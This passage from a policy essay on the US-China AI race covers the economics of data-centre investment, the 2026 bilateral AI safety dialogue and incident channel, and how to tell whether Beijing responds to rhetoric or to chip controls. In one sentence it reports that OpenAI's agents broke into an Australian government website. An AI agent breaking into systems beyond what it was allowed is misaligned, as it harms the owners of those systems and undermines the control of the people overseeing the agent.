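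The companies also expect to make money. Ferguson cites estimates that a few of them could invest up to $9 trillion over the next five years, and calculates that they would need about $900 billion in annual profit to earn a 10 per cent return. Investors wouldn't supply that much just to beat China. Without the race narrative, these companies would probably face more regulation and wait longer for power lines, but they would still be building data centres.

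China's ambitions are also older than the rhetoric about AI. In March 1986 four senior scientists urged Deng Xiaoping to keep up with foreign advances in high technology, and the resulting research programme, known as 863, included work on intelligent computers. The scientists were partly reacting to Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space, so China seems to have been competing only partly for its own reasons.

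### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. About five months earlier, Bessent had attacked the idea of foreign standards.

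At the end of September the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name doesn't mean that the talks are about machines far more capable than people.

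The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the risks of AI and always keep it under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing.

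The two sides scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected them to discuss the basic questions of how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to include more countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, or it would have nothing to pass on.

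The talks show that race rhetoric doesn't make cooperation impossible. In September, Trump was still saying that whoever wins AI wins, yet he agreed to the dialogue that month. An accident over the summer seems to have helped. OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government website, and officials could imagine the confusion if it had been Chinese. A shared fear of accidents can lead two governments to talk even if they don't trust each other.

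It is less clear whether the talks show that the race can be reversed. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump felt free to approve them because he was confident America was ahead. If so, supporters of a large American lead can claim some credit for the dialogue. Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

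The tone between the US and Chinese governments improved a great deal in 2026, but their material competition, including over chips, stayed much the same. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued new rules to limit remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The former officials whom Chow quotes support the dialogue partly because it would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, such knowledge can make teams less careful, particularly if they discover that they are nearly level. Sharing information about accidents and how to prevent them is safer, because it helps a rival to be careful without revealing much about who is ahead or by how much.

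### Telling words from chips

American rhetoric, export controls and new AI models have mostly arrived together, so it is hard to tell which of them Beijing is responding to. Some observations would help to separate their effects.

| What researchers could check | Points to the talk | Points to chips, models and profit |
|---|---|---|
| What Chinese officials cite when they argue for faster AI | American speeches and strategy documents | Lost chip supplies or new American models |
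| When Chinese policy changes | Soon after the rhetoric changes, with the controls unchanged | Soon after new controls or a major model release |
| What happens if the friendlier tone lasts | China puts more effort into safety and less into speed | Chinese plans stay the same |
| What countries outside the rivalry do | They invest much less in AI | They invest heavily too |

The last row already favours the material explanation. In 2025 France announced plans for more than €100 billion of AI investment, and the United Arab Emirates began planning one of the world's largest data centre sites. Neither country is the target of the American race narrative. Both want the income and don't want to depend entirely on foreign suppliers. China would have the same reasons if no American had ever mentioned a race. The comparison is imperfect, since French and Emirati leaders have also heard Americans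 talk of a race, and part of the Emirati plan depends on American companies that want to stay ahead of China.

The friendlier tone of late 2026 provides a better test, because the rhetoric softened while the chip restrictions tightened. If China responds mainly to talk, its policy should relax over the next year or two. If it responds mainly to the loss of chips, it should spend even more on replacing them. But Chinese leaders may not believe the friendlier words, and politicians can change their tone again before anyone can measure the effect.

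Documents from inside the Chinese government would be the best evidence, especially records of officials arguing about whether to slow down. Marshall's office could interview Soviet planners about their real reasons only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Researchers who study China can't count on getting the same chance, but they could ask Chinese scientists and officials now, in private and before the next quarrel over chips, which American words or actions have made their work harder.
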